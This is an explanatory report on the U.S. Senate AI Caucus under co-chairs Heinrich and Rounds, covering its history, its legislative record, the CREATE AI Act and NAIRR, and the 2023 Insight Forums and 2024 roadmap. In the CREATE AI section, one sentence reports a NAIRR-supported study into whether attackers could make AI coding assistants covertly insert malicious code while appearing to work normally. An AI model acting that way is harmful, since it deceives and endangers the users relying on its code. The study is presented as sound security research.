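# The Senate AI Caucus under co-chairs Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds

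## What the Senate AI Caucus is and how its leadership changed

The Senate Artificial Intelligence Caucus is an informal, bipartisan group of United States senators interested in artificial intelligence (AI). Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and Rob Portman, a Republican from Ohio, founded it in March 2019. Portman left the Senate in January 2023, and later that year Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, was co-chair in his place. Heinrich and Rounds are still the co-chairs as of December 2026.

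Heinrich and Rounds have sponsored or cosponsored many AI bills, helped run the Senate's 2023 meetings with AI executives and researchers, and argued over how far the federal government should regulate the technology. It is harder to say how much of this work became law, which depends partly on how little a caucus can do by itself.

### What a caucus can do, and how a bill becomes law

The Office of Senator Mike Rounds, in *Caucus Membership*, describes a caucus as an informal group of members of Congress who work together to promote a shared interest. Rounds belongs to more than 30 of them, including one for motorcycles and one for recreational vehicles. Joining takes a senator little effort, so a long membership list is weak evidence of commitment to the subject.

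Committees and the full chamber can amend, approve or block a bill, but a caucus cannot. When a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee responsible for its subject. If the committee's chair decides to take it up, the committee holds a markup, the session at which members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Most bills never get a markup. After a markup, the Senate and the House must pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override a veto.

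Many AI bills have instead moved through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Senators try to attach their own bills to it because it is so likely to become law. Most of the AI Caucus's early successes came this way, which Portman (2023), in *Written Statement of Senator Rob Portman*, took as a sign of how closely AI policy and national security are tied.

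An authorization is a law that creates or permits a programme, and it often sets a sum that Congress may spend on it. An appropriation is the law that provides the money. Congress can pass an authorization without ever passing the appropriation. The NDAA is an authorization, so funding the programmes in it requires a separate law.

Two of Portman's own bills advanced in the Senate but did not become law. He and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, wrote a Deepfake Task Force Act to develop standards for tracing the origin of digital images and video. (A deepfake is a realistic forgery made with AI.) The Senate's homeland security committee approved the bill twice, but it had not become law by December 2023. The other bill, on the theft of American research, passed the full Senate as part of a larger package and then stalled.

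The present co-chairs have acknowledged that committees hold the power over AI bills. Heinrich said in September 2023 that committees have "individual jurisdictions that touch this space", as quoted in The Hill's *Senate AI co-chairman says action this year unlikely*, and he wanted senators to respect them. *Sen. Young aims for AI report by April* (Chatterjee, 2024) reported that a few months later Rounds and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, asked the senior minority-party member of a major committee for markups on AI bills to begin in the spring. They had to ask because neither the caucus nor its co-chairs could schedule a markup in someone else's committee.

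### The founding in 2019

Heinrich announced the caucus on 12 March 2019 during a session of the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, according to his office's *Heinrich Announces Launch Of Artificial Intelligence Caucus In The U.S. Senate* (2019). The Democrats Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Gary Peters and the Republicans Cory Gardner of Colorado and Joni Ernst of Iowa joined the two founders, giving the caucus three members from each party.

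The trade publication MeriTalk reported at the time that one of the caucus's main aims was to connect members of Congress and their staff with AI experts in companies, universities and the executive branch. The founders meant the caucus to complement the American AI Initiative, through which the White House told federal agencies to prioritise AI research and development. Portman described AI as "a mix of promise and pitfall".

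Four years later, Portman explained more fully why he and Heinrich had founded the caucus. He wrote that the Senate needed "in-house expertise and leadership" on AI. Without it, he feared, other countries would build and use the technology first, which would hurt American competitiveness and weaken democratic control over AI, about which citizens had both hopes and worries.

Congress once had its own source of such expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972 and abolished in the 1990s. Over 23 years, the office produced some 750 reports at the request of committee leaders, and a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators approved the work. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026), companies now fill much of the gap with briefings that tend to favor their own interests. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation,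 a think tank, told Transformer that congressional staff still come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI.

So Portman was right about the problem, and the Senate AI Caucus has not solved it in seven years, though it would be unfair to expect that. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed, while the caucus has no website of its own, only a page on Heinrich's. The caucus can introduce a staff member to an expert, but it has no research staff to check what the expert says.

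### From Portman to Rounds

Portman did not run again in 2022, and his term ended on 3 January 2023. He then joined the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, according to The Hill's *Portman joins right-leaning think tank AEI as public policy fellow*.

It is less clear when Rounds took over. According to the caucus's page, he "has since taken over", but it gives no date. In June 2023 MeriTalk's *Congress Still Near Square One on Possible AI Regulation* called him a member of the caucus, though he could already have been co-chair. The earliest known dated text that calls him co-chair is a release of 11 September 2023, which the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich lists under *Artificial Intelligence*. It announced that "Co-Chair" Rounds and Heinrich would appear together at a Washington Post event the next day. The handover therefore probably took place between January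 and September 2023, as senators paid more attention to AI following ChatGPT's release.

Heinrich trained as an engineer and had followed machine learning for years. Rounds encountered AI through work on detecting cyberattacks on the Armed Services Committee, and then through the illness of his wife, Jean. She was treated for cancer, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*, and died in 2021. Rounds told The Hill (2023) that he had seen advances in technology prolong her life. He expected AI to save lives within "months and years from now, not decades", and compared it to "the Manhattan Project without a defined end". The bills he has written since deal with both medicine and defence.

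Rounds won a third term in November 2026, beating Brian Bengs, an independent who had promised to caucus with neither party, according to Associated Press' *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026). He led 62% to 38% when the race was called, according to South Dakota Searchlight's *Republican US senator defeats independent challenger in South Dakota* (2026). Heinrich had won reelection in 2024. Rounds's office listed him as co-chair during 2026, and no change has been reported since.

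The same election gave Democrats the Senate majority from January 2027. Rounds also chairs the Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*. He can expect to lose that position because the majority party chairs committees and subcommittees. He can keep his caucus post because the caucus has had one co-chair from each party since it began. Some senators already want a stronger body. In late November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported a proposal for a select committee on AI in the next Congress. Unlike the caucus, such a committee would be a formal part of the Senate.

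### Priorities and members

According to *Artificial Intelligence Caucus*, from the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, the caucus seeks "smart policy that balances AI's risks and rewards" to keep the American economy competitive "while maintaining important ethical standards". The founders used almost the same language in 2019.

Hardly anyone in the Senate would vote against the caucus's stated aims of competitiveness and ethics. These aims leave open whether the government should license AI developers, let people sue them, or leave them alone, which is presumably why senators who disagree on those questions can sit in the same caucus. For competitiveness, the founders proposed federal research money and better-trained officials. For ethics, they asked the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science, for research institutes devoted to AI ethics and safety (Office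 of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich, Portman Urge National Science Foundation To Prioritize Safety And Ethics*). They also drafted a bill under which the government would accredit outside organisations to review AI systems used by defence, energy and intelligence agencies and the FBI for harm to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich, *Heinrich, Portman Announce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence Bills*). In both cases the duty fell on the government, and private developers could carry on as before.

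The membership list on the caucus's page is out of date. Its 17 names include Mitt Romney of Utah and Mike Braun of Indiana, who both left the Senate in early January 2025, and Jon Husted of Ohio, who arrived later that month and never served with them. Without Romney and Braun, the list has ten Democrats and five Republicans. Membership is no longer evenly split between the parties, as it was in 2019, but each party still has one co-chair.

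### What the public can learn about its briefings

The caucus's original purpose was to connect staff with experts, and outsiders can find out less about this than about any other part of its work. Heinrich's office says the caucus "regularly engages members and staff in conversation" about developments in AI, but its page lists no topics, speakers or dates. Outsiders can't tell whether the caucus holds one briefing a month or one a year, or whether its experts come mostly from universities or from companies with a stake in the rules. Private briefings are normal on Capitol Hill, and people may well speak more freely in them.

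Other people and groups organised some Senate AI events that are easy to attribute to the caucus. In autumn 2023 the Task Force on American Innovation, an alliance of companies, universities and scientific societies, organised a briefing, attended by Senate staff, on how federal research money had made modern AI possible. Daniel Reed, then chair of the National Science Board, moderated a panel with speakers from IBM, Samsung, Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Michigan. The Computing Research Association's *Recent Advances in AI Only Possible Because of Decades of Federal Investments* (2023) describes the briefing and does not mention the caucus. The AI Working Group, four senators led by Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held the three briefings for all senators in 2023. Heinrich and Rounds also belonged to that group, but it was separate from the caucus. Bernie Sanders,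 the Vermont independent, arranged a private session on AI's dangers for September 2026 with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and two other speakers, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

The House of Representatives has AI caucuses that are separate from the Senate's but have confusingly similar names. The Congressional AI Caucus had 32 members in February 2023 and was bringing in experts and planning education programmes for the rest of Congress, according to *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse* (Goba, 2023). In November 2026, another group of House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with 19 Democrats and seven Republicans according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026). Its founders promised briefings from developers, independent experts and officials.

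### The claim of 15 laws

Heinrich's office credits the caucus with 15 bills that have become law since 2019. That number is plausible, since Portman had already counted eight from 2020 alone by January 2021, according to Nextgov's *New Session Sparks New Priorities for Senate AI Caucus* (2021). The office names only five of the 15. Portman cited three more in his 2023 statement, so readers can look up eight in total.

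| Act | Public law and date | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Forces Digital Advantage Act | 116-92, December 2019 | Dealt with AI training in the armed forces |
| AI in Government Act | 116-260, December 2020 | Set rules for the government's own use of AI and created an AI centre to help agencies adopt it |
| AI Initiative Act | 116-283, January 2021 | Helped to launch the National AI Initiative, which coordinates federal AI research |
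| National AI Research Resource Task Force Act | 116-283, January 2021 | Set up a task force on a shared computing resource for researchers |
| Deepfake Report Act | 116-283, January 2021 | Required a yearly Homeland Security analysis of the threat from deepfakes |
| AI for the Armed Forces Act | 116-283, January 2021 | Put into law a national commission's advice on AI training for the military |
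| AI for the Military Act | 117-81, December 2021 | Extended training in emerging technology for military leaders |
| AI Training Act | 117-207, October 2022 | Provided AI training for federal procurement officers |

A public law's number begins with the number of the Congress that passed it. All eight acts that can be checked were passed by the 116th or 117th Congress, and the 117th ended on the same day as Portman's term, so all eight date from before Rounds became co-chair. Some of the seven unnamed acts may be later, but the page doesn't give enough information to tell. Six of the eight had become law by January 1, 2021, when the caucus was less than two years old, and five of those six became law within a single week.

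Heinrich, Portman and Schatz proposed the AI Initiative Act, which would have authorized $2.2 billion over five years for a national AI strategy, and tried to attach it to the fiscal 2020 defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Martin Heinrich's *Heinrich Files Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as Amendment to Defense Bill*. Agencies could not have spent the money without an appropriation. The fiscal 2021 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) included a modified version a year later, as Heinrich's office noted in *Heinrich Convenes AI Insight Forums On Transparency And Intellectual Property*. President Trump vetoed that NDAA over unrelated matters, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. Portman later wrote that Trump had signed the research resource provision into law, but that provision was part of the vetoed bill.

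A caucus cannot introduce a bill, so a "caucus bill" can only be one that some of its members sponsored, which makes it hard to say how much credit the caucus itself deserves. The sponsors of the AI in Government Act were Portman, Schatz, Gardner and Kamala Harris, according to the Data Coalition, a group that campaigned for it. Heinrich was not a sponsor, and Harris was not one of the caucus's first six members. Several of the other ideas came from the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that Congress created in the fiscal 2019 defence bill, before the caucus existed.

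The caucus still arguably deserves some of the credit. Turning a commission report into law requires someone to draft the text, find a sponsor in the other party and get the result into a bill that will pass, and Heinrich and Portman did this repeatedly. Perhaps they would have done so without calling themselves a caucus. The evidence better supports crediting two persistent senators and their allies than crediting the caucus as an institution.

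The eight acts were also modest in content. They coordinate research, train officials, order a report and set rules for the government's own use of AI. None regulates what private companies build or sell. Portman said in 2023 that the technology was new and the early laws had mostly laid the groundwork. He thought that phase was over and that Congress would now have to debate whether AI needed regulation beyond existing laws.

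## The CREATE AI Act and the case for public research computing

One of the early laws set up a task force to plan the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared federal pool of computing power, data, software and training for researchers. The CREATE AI Act would establish the NAIRR permanently. Heinrich and Rounds have backed the bill in two successive Congresses, with Todd Young and Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat. Committees in both chambers have approved versions of it, but neither full chamber has voted on it.

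### The sponsors' case

Modern AI models are trained on huge amounts of data using specialised chips, and few universities can buy or rent enough of them. In *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, Senator Martin Heinrich's office contrasted the tens of billions of dollars that companies like Google and Meta spend on research each year with the $700 million that the National Science Foundation (NSF) received for AI research in fiscal 2023. The office added that a researcher with only a laptop would need thousands of years to match the AI behind Siri and Alexa. University labs have more computing power than a laptop, but the gap in spending is real.

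If only a few companies can afford the experiments, those companies decide which questions anyone studies. A company has good reason to research how to make its product better and cheaper, but much less reason to pay outsiders to look for the product's flaws. Booker said of researchers who want to work on public problems that high costs "have pushed too many of them to the sidelines", according to *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the House bill, worried that advanced research "might only be done behind closed doors by large companies", according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

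I find no better argument for the bill than the one about safety research.

Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, called independent evaluation of AI models "a national security and public safety imperative" in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office. Outsiders have little reason to take a company's word for the results of tests on its own models, even if it tests them well. Academics have already done some independent evaluation using the NAIRR pilot. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette examined whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code while appearing to work normally, and found a new security risk.

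Other arguments for the bill concern competition with China. Young says that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China". MeriTalk reported that witnesses at a 2025 House hearing on the Chinese company DeepSeek also urged Congress to put the NAIRR into law. But DeepSeek is an awkward example because its model rivalled the leading American ones at lower cost, which suggests that good research may need less computing power than the largest companies use. Rounds emphasises universities in South Dakota. His 2026 statement repeats his 2023 one almost word for word but adds a sentence about helping to achieve the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan.

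The sponsors also speak of "democratizing" AI, which promises too much. The NAIRR could let many more academics study existing models and build smaller, specialised ones, but companies outspend any budget proposed for it so heavily that universities still could not train rivals to the leading models. NSF's examples from the pilot are mostly smaller projects of this kind, including a model that identifies crop pests, a tool for planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer, and a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can untie knots.

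### From a commission's idea to a working programme

The National Security Commission on AI recommended the NAIRR, and Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI did much to develop the idea. The task force began work in June 2021 under the 2020 law. According to NSF, its technical experts came in equal numbers from government, universities and private organisations. In January 2023 it published a plan and recommended that Congress commit $2.6 billion, the American Institute of Physics reported.

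Congress did not provide that money, and the NAIRR began on a much smaller scale through an executive order. In October 2023, President Biden directed NSF to start a pilot within 90 days, and the agency launched it on 24 January 2024. NSF used its existing budget and contributions from other agencies and companies. The first contributions included time on the Department of Energy's Summit supercomputer, NASA datasets and access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to FedScoop.

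The pilot survived Trump's revocation of Biden's order. In its first two years it supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students across all 50 states, with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 outside partners. By September 2026 it had reached about 900 research teams and educators, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026).

NSF is now turning the pilot into a lasting program without waiting for the CREATE AI Act. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). On 1 September, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced a five-year, $35 million NSF award to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations center will coordinate suppliers, run a single online portal and train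 users.

The $35 million award is little more than 1% of the $2.6 billion that the task force recommended, but the two sums would cover different things. The award pays for operations and coordination, not research or infrastructure purchases, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so the computing power still has to come from elsewhere.

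### What the 2026 Senate bill would do

The *CREATE AI Act* (S. 4441, U.S. Congress, 2026) would give NSF's director one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR. Its purposes would be to advance AI research, including research that uses AI, and to develop AI skills in the workforce. The NAIRR would connect researchers and educators to computing power, data, software and teaching materials from federal agencies, states and outside organisations, and would not have to own any computers.

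The director would create a Program Management Office inside NSF and appoint its head. This office would draw up the NAIRR's budget, set its rules and coordinate contributions. It could also hand operational tasks to one or more nongovernmental organisations after an open competition, much as NSF has done with the San Diego center.

Researchers, educators and students could apply if they were based in the United States and affiliated with an eligible institution. Universities, nonprofits, federal bodies and federally funded research centres would be eligible. So would small businesses that had received federal agency funding. The heads of NSF and the White House science office could jointly admit other organisations.

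The bill would bar anyone who works for, or has authority to act for, a country listed in defence law (China, Iran, North Korea or Russia). The test concerns a person's employer, not their nationality, so a Chinese citizen studying at an American university could still apply. A visiting scholar on leave from a Chinese state university would be a harder case, and the bill has no rule for it.

The office could charge fees, but it would have to offer a free tier. The size of that tier would depend on available funds, expected costs and demand. Some users might pay fees based on cost, and the office could spend the fees it collects on the NAIRR without a further appropriation. NSF would also have to publish an annual report on the NAIRR's progress.

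The rules would treat these three applicants differently:

- **A student at a state university** could apply through the university and might get free computing time. Being eligible would not guarantee a place, because the office would still choose among applicants.
- **A researcher at a small firm with a federal research grant** could apply too. The firm might have to pay, since fees could differ by type of user.
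- **A researcher at a start-up without federal funding** could not apply on the strength of that job. The start-up would first have to win agency funding or persuade the two officials to admit it. Joining a consortium would not help, because every member must already be eligible.

The last case fits poorly with some of the bill's support. Austin Carson, the founder of SeedAI, endorsed the bill as a way to remove bottlenecks for "startups, and established businesses alike". But most privately financed start-ups and all large companies would need special permission to use the NAIRR. That limit is defensible, since opening the NAIRR to everyone could turn a research programme into a subsidy for investors.

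S. 4441 does not specify a dollar amount. In 2023, Heinrich's office expected NSF to pay for the NAIRR from the $1 billion a year that an earlier law had authorized for the agency's AI work. But NSF received only $700 million for AI research in fiscal 2023, which shows that an authorization does not guarantee full funding. Heinrich later included $30 million for the NAIRR in a fiscal 2025 spending bill.

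### How the bill has changed since 2023

The original bill, S. 2714, was much longer. U.S. Congress' *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) would have created an interagency steering subcommittee to approve the NAIRR's operating plan, request its budget and set its performance measures. A single outside organisation, the operating entity, would have run the NAIRR day to day. The Senate committee removed the subcommittee in 2024, and the 2026 Senate bill also made the outside operator optional. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved its own version, using the text of its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2385* (2026).

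| | Senate bill, 2023 | Senate committee version, 2024 | Senate bill, 2026 | House committee version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One year | One year | One year | None |
| Oversight | NSF office and interagency subcommittee | NSF office, consulting other agencies | NSF office | NSF director, coordinating with other agencies |
| Outside operator | One, required | One, required | One or more, as needed | One, optional |
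| Ethics and safety | Reviews, plus priority for projects on these subjects | Reviews, without the priority | No specific provision | Review of the NAIRR's resources |

Dropping the subcommittee makes NSF clearly responsible, but it gives the other agencies that supply computers and data less say over how NSF uses those resources.

The loss of the safety provisions matters more. The 2023 bill reserved "a significant percentage" of computing power for projects on subjects such as safety, privacy and ethics, and gave them priority when demand exceeded supply. S. 4441 contains neither rule and does not use the words "safety" or "trustworthy". Young's office nevertheless said publicly that the 2026 bill would focus on AI's safety and trustworthiness. Heinrich's office listed the 2023 bill's goals, including better access for underrepresented groups, a goal the new text also omits. Safety researchers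 could still use the NAIRR, as Colson hopes, but they would compete with everyone else.

The House version has a different weakness in that NSF's director would establish the NAIRR only after finding the pilot successful. The bill also bars eligible institutions from operating in a "foreign country of concern". Read literally, this restriction could exclude an American university with a campus in China, even if the researcher applying had never been there.

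### The votes and the opponents

The Senate Commerce Committee pulled the bill from a planned markup in May 2024, according to the law firm DLA Piper. It approved the bill 19 to 7 on 31 July 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* mistakenly places that vote in 2025.

The committee's summary of the session does not name the seven senators who voted no. Democrats held 14 seats on the committee, so at least five Republicans must have voted yes. Opponents usually explain their opposition in a written report, but the committee sent the bill to the full Senate without one.

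Ted Cruz of Texas, then the committee's senior Republican, made the clearest criticism that day. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, he argued that large technology companies and the political left were helping the government regulate AI in ways that would hurt entrepreneurs and benefit China. Heilweil reported for FedScoop that he "broadly condemned several of the bills", but that does not establish how he voted on the CREATE AI Act. His argument also fits the bill poorly, since it would not regulate private AI development, and the ethics reviews in the 2024 version applied only to the NAIRR and research that used it.

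A House committee approved the companion bill by voice vote on 11 September 2024, and Axios (2024) then described the legislation as ready for floor action in both chambers. But the Senate committee did not formally report its bill until 17 December, when it went on the Senate calendar, according to GovInfo. The bill expired when the Congress ended less than three weeks later.

Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a new House bill, H.R. 2385, in March 2025. Young reintroduced the Senate bill on 29 April 2026, with Heinrich, Rounds and Booker as cosponsors. Young replaced Heinrich as lead sponsor, presumably because Republicans now controlled the Senate. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved H.R. 2385 29 to 0.

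The House bill had not moved further by 2 September, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025), and no floor vote in either chamber has been reported since. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes one of them first. In June, Obernolte was also working on a broader draft that combined the NAIRR with preemption of many state AI laws. A larger package might help the NAIRR become law, but preemption would draw opponents that the NAIRR does not have on its own.

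### Cost, donated computing and duplication

The Computing Research Association, which wants more public computing, warned in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the House bill set no funding level. If Congress passed the bill without an appropriation, the association said, NSF would have to take money from its other work. The association doubted that private donations could fill the gap and questioned whether it would be wise to run the NAIRR without federal support.

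The association was criticising a plan that the House sponsors had presented as a strength of their bill. The sponsors expected donated computing power, data and models to let the NAIRR succeed without "a massive new federal expenditure". The pilot provides some support for that expectation. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and other help, and Microsoft pledged $20 million in cloud credits. Together, these pledges exceed NSF's five-year award for the operations center, although a company's credits probably cost it less than their listed value.

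But relying on donations weakens the sponsors' main argument. They want a public resource so that a few companies do not decide what researchers study, yet donors can restrict their gifts to particular subjects. Anthropic offered model access to ten researchers working on climate change. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. These subjects are worthwhile, but the companies chose them, and they can also stop giving. Federal supercomputers reduce the dependence on donors, and a regular appropriation would reduce it further.

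A weaker objection is that the NAIRR could waste money by duplicating the supercomputers the government already runs for researchers. The NAIRR mainly connects existing machines and datasets, and Bruch describes the strategy as integrating existing capabilities rather than building "isolated infrastructure".

NSF is already building the NAIRR, but the best argument for a law is that the agency could later abandon it. Government Executive reported that NSF began cancelling grants in large numbers in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection. The Senate bill would legally require NSF to establish the NAIRR, so a new director could not simply drop it. Congress could still decline to fund it, and under the House version a director who judged the pilot a failure would not have to establish it.

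## The AI Insight Forums, the 2024 roadmap and their critics

When Heinrich, Rounds and Young introduced the CREATE AI Act in July 2023, they had been meeting since May with Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Senate majority leader, to plan how the whole Senate should respond to AI. Their AI Working Group held three briefings for senators and nine meetings with outside experts, and published a policy roadmap in May 2024.

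### Why Schumer formed a separate group

Schumer had secured all three senators' agreement before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate panel on 16 May 2023, Bloomberg Government reported. The four met in Schumer's office the next day. Heinrich and Rounds knew about AI from the caucus and from defence work. Young had helped Schumer negotiate the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing.

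Schumer could have worked through the Senate AI Caucus, but it has no say over the Senate's schedule. The majority leader largely decides which bills reach the floor, so a group he ran had a better chance of getting bills to a vote.

The four senators thought their colleagues knew too little about AI to legislate, and some colleagues agreed. Marco Rubio, then the top Republican on the Intelligence Committee, told reporters in July 2023, "I just don't particularly know enough about AI yet", according to The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing*. Schumer thought senators would learn too slowly from ordinary hearings, where each gets five minutes for questions. AI also fell under the jurisdiction of nearly every committee, so none could deal with it alone.

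AI legislation needed support from both parties because Republicans controlled the House and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Rounds suggested a wide-ranging bill similar to the annual defence bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan Senate group looks to tackle AI legislation* (2023). Representative Don Beyer, who later cosponsored the House CREATE AI Act, expected separate bills instead because "big comprehensive bills, they're really hard to pass".

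### Three briefings for all senators

In a letter of 6 June 2023, Schumer (2023) and the other three invited every senator to briefings on the state of AI, its future and its use by the military and intelligence agencies. Schumer told the Senate on 13 June that Antonio Torralba, a machine-learning professor at MIT, was the speaker for the first briefing.

The second briefing, on 11 July, was classified. Intelligence and defence officials spoke to about 70 senators, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. At the third, on 26 July, federal scientists described where the technology was heading. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, stressed afterwards the need for federal investment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer’s third briefing on AI* (2023).

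The co-chairs wanted their colleagues to learn different lessons about AI. Heinrich warned after the classified briefing that chatbots produced plausible English but were "not built to tell you the truth". Rounds wanted senators to stop seeing AI as "a boogeyman" and to understand it as a machine that people had programmed.

### The nine forums

The AI Insight Forums ran from September to December 2023. The four senators moderated them and invited their colleagues and relevant staff to listen. The figures below come from the participant lists in Miller's *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (2023).

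| Subject | Date in 2023 | Experts | Main points of agreement or dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening forum | 13 September | 22 | All saw a role for government, but they split over creating an AI agency |
| Innovation | 24 October | 21 | All wanted large federal research budgets, but they differed over regulation |
| Workforce | 1 November | 15 | Union leaders wanted workers to have a say in how employers use AI |
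| High-impact uses | 1 November | 16 | Bias in lending and hiring, and the value and dangers of facial recognition |
| Elections and democracy | 8 November | 18 | Whether labels on AI-made content would prevent deception |
| Privacy and liability | 8 November | 16 | Broad support for privacy rules, and debate over who should pay for harm |
| Transparency and copyright | 29 November | 19 | The actors' union and film studios differed over protecting a person's likeness |
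| Long-term risks | 6 December | 17 | How likely AI was to cause a catastrophe |
| National security | 6 December | 21 | Companies wanted more spending, and civil liberties groups wanted enforceable safeguards |

The first forum had by far the most prominent participants. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Altman met with union leaders, civil rights leaders and researchers. Schumer moderated the morning session and Rounds the afternoon session. The roadmap's appendix lists 31 participants instead of 22, apparently because it includes the deputies who replaced some executives after lunch.

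Schumer said afterwards that about 70 senators attended that day. They could listen but not ask questions. Rounds (2023) nevertheless wrote in his newsletter, *Weekly Rounds Up*, that the guests had "answered all of our most pressing questions".

Far fewer senators came to the later forums. Besides the hosts, Miller lists eleven senators who attended part of the two forums on 8 November, two at the forum on long-term risks and five at the one on national security. Bill Cassidy of Louisiana is the only Republican on these lists across the last five forums, apart from Rounds and Young. Staff filled many of the seats and may have passed on what they heard, but attendance was still poor for a series meant to educate senators and build agreement between the parties.

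Some who attended the first forum found it useful. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected it to be "a nothingburger" but said she learned a lot.

### What Heinrich and Rounds argued

Rounds's opening statement to the first forum, obtained by Fox News, covered military strength, the erosion of trust as fake images improved, and the need to attract foreign scientists. He wanted America to lead in AI so that its soldiers would have "every advantage". He treated the role of Congress as an open question and warned against "simple solutions to complex problems".

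The next day Rounds and Schumer named elections as an early priority, according to News From The States' *U.S. Senate to examine AI’s wide-ranging impact, Schumer and Rounds say*. Rounds wanted to identify misinformation without violating free speech, and admitted that finding a method both parties accepted would be "a real challenge". He also relayed a suggestion from the forum that experts from national laboratories and universities form a body to advise agencies and Senate committees.

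Heinrich focused more on which uses of AI needed rules. Before the first forum, he told a Washington Post audience that regulators should not stifle low-risk uses, MeriTalk reported. But he wanted tests that would show "with a great deal of certainty" how systems that drive cars or control other machinery would behave.

After the first forum, Heinrich told reporters that the conversation had not fallen into "dogmatic or partisan lines", according to his office's *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum*. After the second, he argued that keeping America's lead would itself require "sufficient guardrails", according to his office's *Heinrich Convenes Second Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum Focused on Innovation* (2023).

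Rounds worried more that regulation might drive AI development away. In December, when the European Union was about to finish its AI Act, he predicted that strict European rules would "chase AI development to the United States". He did not want American rules to then drive it to U.S. adversaries.

The two positions are compatible in principle, since Congress could regulate only dangerous uses. But someone would have to decide which uses are dangerous, and the forum on long-term risks showed how hard that would be.

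Schumer opened the forum by asking each of the 17 experts for their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be disastrous for humanity. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a double-digit figure. Others said zero. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the answers of zero "coincided almost perfectly" with a financial interest in AI. Schumer said some participants were less alarmed than he had expected.

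### The roadmap

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group released its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. It has no legal force and contains no bill text. The senators described it as a list of areas of agreement that deserved consideration in the Senate, and left committees to write the legislation.

The senators' most precise recommendation was that Congress raise spending on AI innovation outside defence to at least $32 billion a year "as soon as possible". The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, which had proposed $8 billion in fiscal 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion from 2026. All the experts at the innovation forum had endorsed at least those amounts. The senators asked for an emergency appropriation to close the gap with current spending, but did not propose a way to pay for it.

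The money would fund research across government, semiconductor programmes, prize competitions and the testing of AI systems, among other things. The senators also backed the CREATE AI Act and funding for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. They supported more money for defence but did not name a sum.

The roadmap's clearest regulatory commitment was to "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law". The senators believed that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws should apply to AI, and asked committees to look for gaps. They wrote that an opaque system "may be unacceptable" where a law requires people to understand how an automated system reached a decision. They encouraged committees to consider bills on AI-made sexual images, children's safety online, worker retraining and high-skilled immigration. They also encouraged them to consider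 a ban on social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour.

The roadmap also dealt with the most advanced models, in more detail than some of its critics might lead one to expect. The senators encouraged companies to test their systems and not to release any that failed industry standards. They asked committees to:

- develop a framework for deciding when the government should require tests before a model's release;
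- consider rules based on a model's capabilities, and update them as the technology changed;
- define AGI, estimate its likelihood and dangers, and develop policy on that basis;
- work out when a model would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it.

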